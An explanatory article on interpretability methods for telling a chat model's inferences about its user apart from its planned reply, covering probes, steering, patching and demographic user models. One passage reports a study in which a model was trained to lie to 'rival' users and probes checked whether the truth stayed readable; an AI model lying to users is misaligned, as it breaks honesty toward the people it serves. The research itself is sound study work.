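# Separating a Language Model's Representation of the User from Its Planned Response

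## The question and the parts of a chat model it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that developers have trained further so that the text they predict is a useful reply to a user. The model does a long calculation to turn a message into a reply, and anyone with access to the model can record every number in that calculation. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent. One of its harder problems is interpreting the numbers just before a reply begins, when the model has processed the whole message but has not yet produced a word. They may represent what the model has inferred about the user, its planned reply, or a mixture of both.

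In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 several messages, including one in which a user writes "My boss fired me today after fifteen years with no warning or explanation" and then asks, "What do you think?" Suppose that a pattern of activity associated with sadness appears inside the model before the reply starts. The pattern could represent the user's sadness. It could just as well represent the planned reply, since a decent reply to this message would also be sombre and sympathetic. Or, because phrases like "fired me" and "no warning" are common in unhappy texts, the pattern may simply accompany those words, whoever writes them and whatever the reply.

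All three readings make the same prediction for this message, so telling them apart requires other messages. For example, someone might paste the same sentence from a short story and ask for a punctuation check. The message then contains sad words but gives no sign that the user is sad. Someone who really has lost the job, but asks only how much notice the law requires after fifteen years, may be miserable and get a dry answer.

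A *user-state representation* is activity in the model that records what the model infers about the user, such as emotion, belief, intent or background, whether or not the inference is correct. A *response plan* is activity that is present before the first word of the reply, carries information about the reply and helps to cause it. Neither term implies that the model feels anything or deliberates.

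### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes as words, word fragments and special characters. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its layers then revise that vector one after another. Nearly all current chat models share this design, called a transformer.

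The layers revise by adding. Each one computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back in, so that the vector at any point is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel between layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field's methods, write one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

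x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The vector at one token position and one layer is an *activation*. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues note that information a layer adds persists unless a later layer deletes it. So if an early layer adds information about sadness at the word "fired", that information may still be in the activation many layers later, even if no later layer uses it.

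The feed-forward step processes each token position separately. Attention moves information between positions by reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another. In a chat model, it can only draw on the current position and earlier ones, so the activation at "fired" cannot reflect the fifteen years mentioned later in the sentence. The activation at the closing question mark can reflect the entire message, so what a researcher finds there may have very little to do with punctuation.

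After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

### The chat template and the handoff token

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. Software therefore uses a *chat template* to join the messages of a conversation into one sequence, with control tokens that mark who is speaking. The user's message becomes the user turn. The template then usually adds a few tokens that open the assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without those opening tokens, according to the guide, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

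In Anthropic's format, the speakers' labels are "Human" and "Assistant", each followed by a colon. For the user who lost the job, the sequence ends with the question mark after "think", the word "Assistant", and a colon. The question mark is the *last user token*, the final token of the user's message. The final colon is the *handoff token*, the last template token before the reply.

Handoff tokens differ between models. Hugging Face shows two models built on the same base. One closes the user's message with a marker and goes straight into the reply, while the other first inserts a label for the assistant. *Breaking the Block* (2025) lists other markers for the Llama and Qwen families. Researchers also use different names for the position. Sofroniew and colleagues use "Assistant colon", *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* uses "post-instruction token", and *Refusal Reads Only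 a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses "decision token".

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) explains why so much research looks at these two positions. Attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so the last user token is the first position where an activation can represent the whole request. The template tokens after it are the same for every request. The model computes the first token of its reply from the last layer at the handoff token, so the information that determines that first token must be present there. If two conversations differ only in the user's message, any difference between their activations at the handoff token must therefore come from that message.

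This makes the handoff token a natural place to look for a response plan, but what is found there need not be a plan, since attention can also carry information about the user's sadness to the colon. *EmoRSS* (2026), a paper on emotional messages and refusals, justifies reading at this position because the activation there directly determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply. That guarantee covers only one token, and a first token such as "That" could open a condolence or a lecture. The architecture does not require the model to have settled the rest by then, because attention can return to "fired" at every later token.

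### Why a text predictor would represent the user and the reply

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses an imaginary encyclopaedia to explain why this training might produce a representation of a person. Some of the encyclopaedia's authors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. The encyclopaedia as a whole is incoherent, but an article is coherent if its author has consistent beliefs. A model can predict the next sentence better if it can work out from the opening sentences which kind of author is writing.

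The internet resembles this encyclopaedia but has far more kinds of author. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and write. The model receives only the text, but these hidden causes influence what comes next, so inferring them can help it predict the next words. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these representations then affect what the models predict.

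The same goes for people a text describes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Emotions matter too, because, as Sofroniew and colleagues observe, a frustrated customer words things differently from a satisfied one.

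A chat has two authors, and the author changes at the handoff token, a colon. While the model processes the user turn, an estimate of the user's mood helps it predict the user's next words. From the colon onwards, the model predicts the words of the Assistant, a character whose replies developers have shaped in a later phase of training by reinforcing some responses and discouraging others. Representing the user's mood is still useful there, but now because the mood affects what a good reply would be.

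A model has reason to represent more of its reply than the next token, because early words constrain later ones. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of rhyme. The last word of a line has to both rhyme and make sense, and a writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the end of the line may find that no word does both. A reply to the dismissed employee is constrained more loosely, but if it is going to move from commiseration to advice about severance pay, its opening should allow for that shift.

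So a text predictor can use both kinds of information. They are hard to tell apart because the user's sadness is a cause of the reply's sympathy, and the two mostly rise and fall together across ordinary conversations. The training objective doesn't require the network to store them separately, and it could use one pattern for both wherever they coincide.

### Directions, probes and interventions

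The "pattern of activity" in the opening case usually means a *direction*, a line in the space of possible activations along which some property varies. A researcher can find a direction for sadness by averaging the activations from many texts about sad characters and subtracting the average for other emotions, which is roughly what Sofroniew and colleagues did. If v is the resulting vector and x is the activation at the colon, the sadness direction is called active when the dot product x · v is high.

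A *feature* is a property that a model encodes in its activations, usually as a direction. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) refers to a large body of evidence that models encode features this way. Researchers can look for features without choosing the property in advance by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Someone then has to name each entry by looking at the texts on which it is active. An entry labelled "sadness" might respond to sad users, sad replies or sad vocabulary, and the label doesn't show which.

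A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. They might collect activations at the colon for hundreds of messages, label each user as sad or not, and train the probe to predict the labels. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations but, as Zhang and colleagues caution, not that the model uses it. In addition, if the model was going to reply sympathetically to every sad user in the training set, the probe may have learned to detect the planned sympathy rather than the user's sadness.

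*Steering* means changing the activation during a run and observing the effect on the output. The researcher replaces x with x + αv, where α sets the strength (a negative α removes sadness), and lets the model write its reply to the dismissed employee. A gloomier reply would show that the direction influences what the model writes, which a probe can't establish. But the direction could still represent the user's sadness rather than the tone of the planned reply, since a model that represents its user as sadder should also write a gloomier reply.

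*MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for such experiments, describes *patching* as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the corresponding place in a run on another, and measuring how the output changes. A researcher could copy the activation at the colon from the conversation about the dismissal into a conversation where the boss has promoted the user, and measure the change in the probability that the reply opens with "Sorry". A large rise would show that something at that position and layer helps cause the commiseration, but it wouldn't show what, because the copied vector contains everything the model had stored there.

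An *attribution graph* shows, for one prompt, which features contributed to which others and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calculates each link as the activity of the source feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. For the dismissed employee, the graph might run from the word "fired", through features for job loss, to features that promote "Sorry" as the next token. Ameisen and colleagues find it easiest to label features that respond to particular words, which are common in early layers, and features that promote particular words, which are common in late ones. A feature for the user's sadness would more likely be among the abstract features in the middle layers, which are harder to interpret. The graph is also computed from a more readable substitute for the original model. Because it holds the attention patterns fixed,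 it can show what information reached the colon but not why attention moved it there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat graphs as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original model.

### Why the answer matters in practice

A company that wants to notice when its users are in distress, so that it can show them a helpline or bring in a person, needs a signal that tracks the user's emotional state even when the reply is dry, as with the dismissed employee who asks only about notice periods. To stop bad replies before they go out, it needs a signal that tracks the planned reply. If the model is about to tell the dismissed employee to cheer up, measuring the user's sadness won't show that the reply is bad. An alarm based on that measurement would go off for every unhappy user, even when the model was about to answer well.

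A sadness score that mixes the two could look excellent in testing, because most sad users in the test conversations would be getting sympathetic replies. It would be least reliable when a distressed user is about to receive a callous reply, the case both monitors most need to catch. Interventions carry a similar risk. A developer who finds the replies too gloomy might subtract the sadness direction at the colon. This makes the reply lighter if the direction represents only the reply's tone, but if it also represents the model's estimate of how the user feels, the dismissed employee may get a cheerful reply about new beginnings.

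## What counts as separate, and how it is tested

A sadness score at the colon could reflect the user's distress, the sympathy of the reply, the wording of the message or the situation the message describes. The situation can differ from the distress, since losing a job is usually sad but some people are delighted to go. The four mostly occur together, but a handful of messages can separate them.

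| Message | Sad words | Distressed user | User has lost a job | Sympathetic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dismissed employee asks what the model thinks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A writer pastes the same sentence from a story for a punctuation check | yes | no | no | no |
| A miserable ex-employee asks only about notice periods | no | yes | yes | no |
| Someone who hated the job announces a generous redundancy deal | no | no | yes | no |
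| A card maker wants a verse about loss | yes | no | no | yes |

A feature for the user's distress should be active for the first and third messages only. A feature for a sympathetic reply should be active for the first and the last. Wording is the easiest of the four to overlook. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only short runs of words and letters did about as well as published probes of users' age, gender, education and economic status.

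### Four senses of "separate"

Suppose a researcher finds a feature for the user's distress and another for a caring reply, and concludes that the model represents them separately. This could mean any of four things, each of which can be true without the others. The two features might have different directions, at right angles or nearly so. They might sit at different token positions or in different layers. They might vary independently, so that either can change while the other stays the same. Or they might have independent causal effects, so that altering one does not alter the other.

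The directions for a user's distress and for a planned caring reply can be at right angles at the colon. Their readings will still rise and fall together if every distressed user gets a caring reply and nobody else does. Removing the distress direction will also remove the caring reply if later layers turn distress into care.

Representations at different positions are not necessarily separate. Attention can copy an estimate of distress from the question mark to the colon. Both positions then hold the same information along the same direction, and erasing the estimate at the question mark also erases the copy.

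Two properties can vary independently and still share a direction and a position. A model could store the user's distress and its own plan for a caring reply as one number along a line: 0 for neither, 1 for distress alone, 2 for a caring reply alone and 3 for both. Either property can change without the other, and both can be read from the number, but a researcher who raises it from 1 to 2 switches distress off and the caring reply on.

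*Independent causal effects.* Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors. If the model writes distress along a and the caring reply along a + b, the two directions are only 45 degrees apart. Later layers can still read distress from the activation x as x · (a − b), which doesn't change when a + b is added to x, and the reply as x · b, which doesn't change when a is added. So each property can be altered alone, at a single position, even if the two always coincide in ordinary conversations.

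Which sense of "separate" matters depends on the purpose. A monitor needs the two representations to vary independently, because it must track the user accurately even when the reply is unusual. Someone who wants to edit the model needs to know how changing one representation affects the other. Complete causal independence would be a strange goal, since an assistant's estimate of the user's distress ought to influence its reply. It is more reasonable to expect independence in one direction, so that changing the planned reply doesn't change the estimate of the user.

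### A probe that learns the reply by mistake

A small calculation shows how a probe can go wrong even when the two directions are perfectly distinct. Let the activation at the colon be

h = U·a + R·b + noise

where a and b are again unit vectors at right angles. U is 1 if the user is distressed and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if the reply will be caring and 0 otherwise. Half the users are distressed, and U equals R in 95% of conversations. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate.

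A difference-of-means probe for distress subtracts the average activation for calm users from the average for distressed users. Of the distressed users, 95% get a caring reply, so their average is a + 0.95b. Of the calm users, 5% do, so theirs is 0.05b. The probe's direction is the difference:

w = (a + 0.95b) − 0.05b = a + 0.9b

Almost half of this probe is about the reply. To classify a message, the researcher computes the score w · h and compares it with a threshold halfway between the two averages. The halfway point is 0.5a + 0.5b, which has a score of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(1² + 0.9²), or about 0.404. That gives an accuracy for each combination:

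| U | R | Share of conversations | Average score | Margin on the correct side of 0.95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 1.9 | 0.95 (2.35 standard deviations) | 99.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 0 | 0.95 (2.35) | 99.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 1.0 | 0.05 (0.12) | 54.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.9 | 0.05 (0.12) | 54.9% |

The probe's overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99.1% + 0.05 × 54.9%, or about 97%. But on the 5% of conversations where the reply does not match the user, its accuracy is 54.9%, barely better than chance.

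A crossed design fixes this problem. The researcher collects equal numbers of all four combinations of user state and reply, so half of the distressed users and half of the calm ones get a caring reply. The averages become a + 0.5b and 0.5b, and their difference is a. The threshold is now 0.5 and the noise 0.3, which gives a margin of 1.67 standard deviations and an accuracy of about 95% in every row. The faulty probe scores slightly higher on ordinary conversations, at 97%, because it also uses the reply as evidence about the user. A researcher who compared the two probes only on ordinary conversations would therefore choose the faulty one.

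Accuracy can also fall far below chance. If the reply leaves a stronger trace in the activation, 2b instead of b, the same procedure yields a + 1.8b. Accuracy on the mismatched conversations then drops to about 2%, because the probe labeled "distress" tracks the reply almost perfectly.

### Crossed designs in real models

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced this kind of reversal in real models. In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the other one. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be measuring either.

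Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival, then tested the probes on rival conversations. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random case of 1 above a random case of 0, so guessing scores 0.5. At the last layer, a probe fitted only on ally conversations scored 0.006, while one fitted on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations, so ordinary validation doesn't catch the problem.

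Jayabahu's mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the crossing. The main difficulty with crossing is getting the mismatched cases, which are rare and which someone has to find and label. Constructing them can tie the reply to another feature of the conversation. To get a dry reply to a distressed user, for example, a researcher might have the user ask about notice periods, and a probe for dry replies could then learn to detect legal questions. It helps to produce the mismatch in several ways, such as a change of topic, an instruction to be brief or a different system prompt, and to test the probe on mismatches produced in a way not used in training.

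### Comparing positions and layers

A researcher can also ask at which token or layer a property becomes readable. If distress is readable at the last user token and the tone of the reply only at the handoff token, the two look like successive steps. In Jayabahu's game, a bit that the prompt stated outright was readable by layer 4. When the model had to work the bit out by comparing the lengths of two queues, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. This delay is evidence that the probe was reading a computed result rather than a copy of some word in the prompt.

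Finding two properties at two token positions is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because information about the reply may already be present at the question mark, and information about the user may still be present at the colon. Jayabahu also points out that "the third token from the end" is a different kind of token in different model families, so researchers comparing models have to align tokens by role.

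The layer where a property is easiest to read is not necessarily the layer where it most affects the output. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of multimodal models, found that steering generally worked best at earlier layers than probing did. The paper's explanation is that probing works best once a representation is complete, whereas steering has to happen while later layers can still rewrite it. One model, MiniCPM, was an exception and responded to steering only at late layers.

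### Why the angle between two directions proves little

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, w) = v · w / (|v| |w|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A cosine near 0 between a user direction and a reply direction is not enough to show that the model keeps the two apart, because nearly any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to a right angle. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) puts the average cosine of two random directions at 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. That is 0.016 to 0.020 for activations with 2,560 to 4,096 entries.

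Sampling error also lowers cosines, so a researcher needs to know how similar separate estimates of the same direction are. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) checked this in a speech model, using recordings by ten speakers. A direction for anger built from half the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. These values are so close that the method barely distinguished the two emotions, though 0.60 alone might suggest that they were related but distinct. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a better result on the same kind of check. It built 1,036 concept directions from stories, and the distance from each to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise in its own direction.

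Two directions at an exact right angle may still not be separate in the other senses. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that a right angle has no bearing on whether two readings are statistically independent. For example, if all activations have the same length, a large component along one direction leaves less room for a component along any other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested causal effects with two directions at right angles, each of which controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Removing either one at a given layer necessarily leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but it weakened the other in later layers, because those layers mix the two. The paper therefore proposes a stricter standard, *representational independence*, which requires that removing one direction not change how strongly the other is present at any layer. It found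 refusal directions that roughly meet this standard, but only by searching for them specifically.

Very different vectors can also do the same job. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted steering vectors for five traits by two methods. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, which means they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Their explanation is that later layers ignore many directions. If J is the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into a change in the output, and Jv₀ = 0, then

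J(v + v₀) = Jv

so adding v₀ changes the vector and its angles but not its effect. The argument is sound for small changes. The experiment is less decisive, since two vectors that hardly affect the text would also look equivalent.

A high cosine between two probes can also be misleading. In the worked example, the faulty probe for distress is a + 0.9b and the corresponding probe for a caring reply is 0.9a + b. Their cosine is 1.8/1.81, or 0.994, although the model's own directions for the two properties are at right angles.

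Comparing whole activations instead of directions can hide a real difference. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, had three chat models play 30 personas. Linear probes identified the persona with an average AUROC of 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80 in the three models. Classifying each activation by the personas of its nearest neighbours, measured by cosine similarity, gave 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57. Cosine similarity takes in every dimension of the activation, and most of the variation had little to do with the persona.

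### What triggers a feature and what it promotes

For features from a sparse autoencoder, researchers can score the input side and the output side separately. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, start by multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into token scores. This yields the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which are also on that list. For the *output score*, they amplify the feature while the model processes a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and see how far the listed tokens rise. If the highest-ranked listed token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of size V, they compute

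P = (1 − r/V) · p

and the output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without.

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Across randomly sampled features, high input scores were typical in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

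These scores are less useful for separating the user from the reply in the middle layers, where both tend to be low and where one would expect an abstract estimate of the user's mood. Both scores also depend on lists of tokens. A feature that responds to distressed users however they express themselves would get a low input score, and a plan to be gentle need not promote any particular word.

Descriptions in ordinary language are more flexible. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, test them against both a feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, a judge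 model is given three sets of texts, each written with a different feature amplified, and has to pick the set that fits the description. Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, and combinations did best overall.

One reported feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words about war. Its inputs and outputs together suggest phrases such as "trade war", though neither fully describes the feature alone. A feature could similarly respond to distressed users and promote "Sorry". It would then be a mistake to ask whether the feature represents the user or the reply, because it connects the two.

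### Steering, then asking about each

A more direct test is to add a direction and check separately how it affects the model's estimate of the user and its reply. Say a researcher adds a candidate distress direction while the model processes the dismissed employee's message. In one run, the model replies to the message. In another, the researcher asks it how the user feels. If both the reply and the answer become sadder, the direction probably affects the model's estimate of the user. If only the reply changes, the direction is more likely to concern the reply's tone. The runs need to be separate because a model that has just written a gloomy reply may infer from it that the user is unhappy.

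Asking a model about its state can change that state, because the question is new input. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tracked four states, such as sad versus happy, in eight models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, and asked the models to rate those states from 0 to 9. They compared the probe score at the start of the model's answer with the score at the start of its reply to the user's real next message. The rating question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous response shifted it by just as much. If a rating measures the model's state at all, it therefore mostly measures the state after the question.

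The ratings were also not specific to the user. Steering along a probe moved the matching rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, but the models' ratings of themselves were almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". A higher rating for the user's sadness may therefore mean only that steering has made every answer sadder. Asking the model to rate the boss mentioned in the same message would be a useful control, because if the boss is also rated sadder, the direction isn't specific to the user. Research on refusals uses a related safeguard, the reply inversion test, in which the model has to answer with an agreeing word if a request is harmful.

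### Readable without being used

Each of these tests can reveal information that doesn't affect the reply. The residual stream keeps whatever no layer removes, so a probe can detect the user's distress at the colon even if no later layer reads that direction. The model's estimate of distress may be left over from predicting the user's own words. A probe also has its own weights, trained to extract the property, and the model may have nothing equivalent.

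Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, give an example from gambling and investment, where people take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is settled or still on paper. They computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, and it distinguished settled from unsettled outcomes, including in prompts that another model had written. When they steered the model along this direction at five strengths, one of them negative, the median change in its wager was zero each time. But they steered at only one layer, and many of the steered answers broke the required format, so the model might still use the information elsewhere.

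The features that a probe relies on can also differ from those that drive the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranked sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B twice, first by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and then by how much a small change in them would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would predict just 0.6. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that the coefficients used to select features for a task were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects of steering those features, and had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the task. In refusals, too, only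 a small part of what the model represents about a request seems to affect the decision.

A strong steering effect is also ambiguous. Jayabahu steered an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B along both probe directions and measured how often it told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. The mixed probe detected the truth far more accurately, but steering along it moved that rate only between 37% and 52%, compared with 16% to 93% for the ally-only probe. The worked example suggests one possible reason. Its faulty distress probe is a + 0.9b, so steering along it directly changes the reply through b. Replies would become more caring even if the model's estimate of the user's distress had no influence on them.

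## What models infer about their users

Much of the research on how models represent their users concerns age, gender, education and nationality rather than distress. These traits are convenient to study because they rarely change during a conversation and people can report them in a survey. But they raise the same difficulty as emotion. A model that infers its user is a child will probably plan a simpler reply, so a probe that separates children from adults may be detecting that plan rather than the model's representation of the user's age.

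*Language Models Model Us* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 could infer demographic facts about people solely from essays they had written. This result concerns what a model writes when asked. Finding out whether a model makes these inferences unasked usually requires access to its activations.

### Reading probes and control probes

In 2024, as part of their work on a dashboard for conversational AI, Yida Chen and colleagues looked for such inferences inside Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had two language models play users of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status, and trained linear probes to predict the attribute from the activations. Pranjal Garg, who re-examined their data in *How High Is 0.6?*, describes two kinds of probe. *Reading probes* use activations recorded after an added prompt about the user, such as "I think the gender of this user is", while *control probes* use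 activations recorded at the end of the user's message. Depending on the attribute, the reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate and the control probes 91% to 96%.

Control probes are named for their use in steering. Chen and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights for a chosen group to the activations at several layers to make the model treat the user as a member of that group. Steering worked better with control probes than with reading probes, even though the control probes were less accurate.

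The simplest explanation is a mismatch between the positions used for training and those used for steering. Steering changes activations in an ordinary conversation, and only the control probe learned its direction from such activations.

A second explanation is that the reading probe detects the model's planned response. After "the gender of this user is", the model's next word would naturally be "female" or "male", and a probe at that position can score well by detecting that upcoming word. Adding the probe's direction to an ordinary conversation, where the user never requested that answer, might then promote the word "female" without changing much else. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) reports a similar effect with probes trained after the same sentence. As steering strength increased, the model's answers mentioned the user's group more and more,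 until they consisted only of the group's name.

The control probe may have the opposite weakness. At the end of the user's message, the model may already be preparing its reply, and that reply is presumably more likely to be child-friendly when the role-played user is a child. The probe could then represent a mixture of information about the user and the planned reply, and it would steer well for the same reason as the faulty distress probe in the worked example.

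The accuracies don't show which explanation is right. The mismatch of positions probably accounts for some of the difference, but the other two explanations could also be true. A researcher could test the control probe by keeping the user's messages fixed and using the system prompt to require very short, simple sentences. If the probe's output shifted towards "child", the probe would be at least partly measuring the reply.

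### How much of the score comes from wording

High accuracy may also say little about the model, because the text might give the attribute away to anyone who counts words. Garg compares each probe score with two reference points. Let T be the property to predict, I the full input that the model receives, and O a limited description of that input, such as its word counts. For a numerical property, the reference points are

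floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

The floor is the largest share of the variation in T that anyone could predict from O alone. The ceiling is the largest share that anyone could predict from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, the range in which a probe can show that the model has worked out something beyond O. If a probe on the activations explains a share R² of the variation, its normalised score is

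U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that does no better than O scores 0, and one that recovers everything the input supports scores 1. For categorical attributes such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

A test of a user model has no headroom when the conversation either states the trait or gives no evidence of it. If a child mentions being in third grade, the words already give away their age, which raises the floor to the ceiling. If someone asks only for a cake recipe, nothing in the message reveals their age, so the ceiling is no higher than the floor. A useful test needs conversations where the trait can be inferred but isn't stated.

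Garg estimated the floor for Chen and colleagues' conversations without a language model, using a classifier based only on single words, two-word phrases, and runs of two to four characters. The ceiling is unknown, so Garg set it to 1, which can only lower a positive score.

| Attribute | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | U, reading | U, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
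| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

Every reading probe falls inside the floor's 95% interval, and every control probe falls below the floor. The normalised scores exaggerate the differences because a floor of 0.97 leaves only 0.03 of headroom, so a probe four points below the floor scores below −1. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison.

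The classifier was as accurate with the user's turns alone, at 0.91 to 0.98, so the clues are in what the role-played user writes. When Garg trained it on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 0.76 to 0.90. Some of the clues therefore come from the writing style of the model playing the user rather than from the attribute.

Garg concludes only that high accuracy on these conversations can't establish whether the model has a user model, since the conversations were meant to reveal the attribute. The analysis also doesn't explain away the steering results, because it doesn't test whether the model uses the information.

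Training a probe on one sort of clue about a person and testing it on another would give stronger evidence. Probes for truth have been tested in a similar way. In one published test that Garg re-examined, probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger then judged Spanish–English translations with an accuracy of 0.97. A classifier trained on the wording of the same statements scored 0.49, no better than chance, because nothing it had learned about numbers helped with Spanish.

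### Stated traits and stereotypes

Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Their own objection to Chen and colleagues' data was that a language model playing a woman conveys her gender largely through stereotypes. A probe trained on such conversations can't show how much the probed model relies on stereotypes to infer gender.

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user either states a trait in the first message, such as being 16 years old, or gives no information. The user then asks for advice six times, about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations the topics are neutral, such as bread, and in others they fit a stereotype about a group, such as miso soup for Asian users. The researchers trained the probes only on the first messages, with an extra class for "no information", so the training data contained no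 stereotyped topics. They then applied the probes to later turns in the conversations, using Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

When the user hadn't stated a race, stereotypical topics strongly affected the probes' predictions. The Gemma probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. The Llama probe never predicted it for neutral topics but did so in 24.6% of the stereotyped conversations. The probes therefore could not have merely memorised the wording of the introductions.

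The result does not establish that the inference is about the user. A direction that separates "I am Asian" from "I am Hispanic" might respond to anything associated with Asia, whoever it concerns. A good control would be a user who asks about miso soup because a friend is coming to dinner. The probes also seem to have been unreliable far from their training data. In neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", perhaps because template sentences about a favourite food sound childish.

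In other conversations, the user stated one identity and then raised topics stereotypically associated with another. Stating an identity usually reduced the effect of the stereotypes but did not always remove it. When users said they were white, for example, the Gemma probe consistently predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The Llama probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

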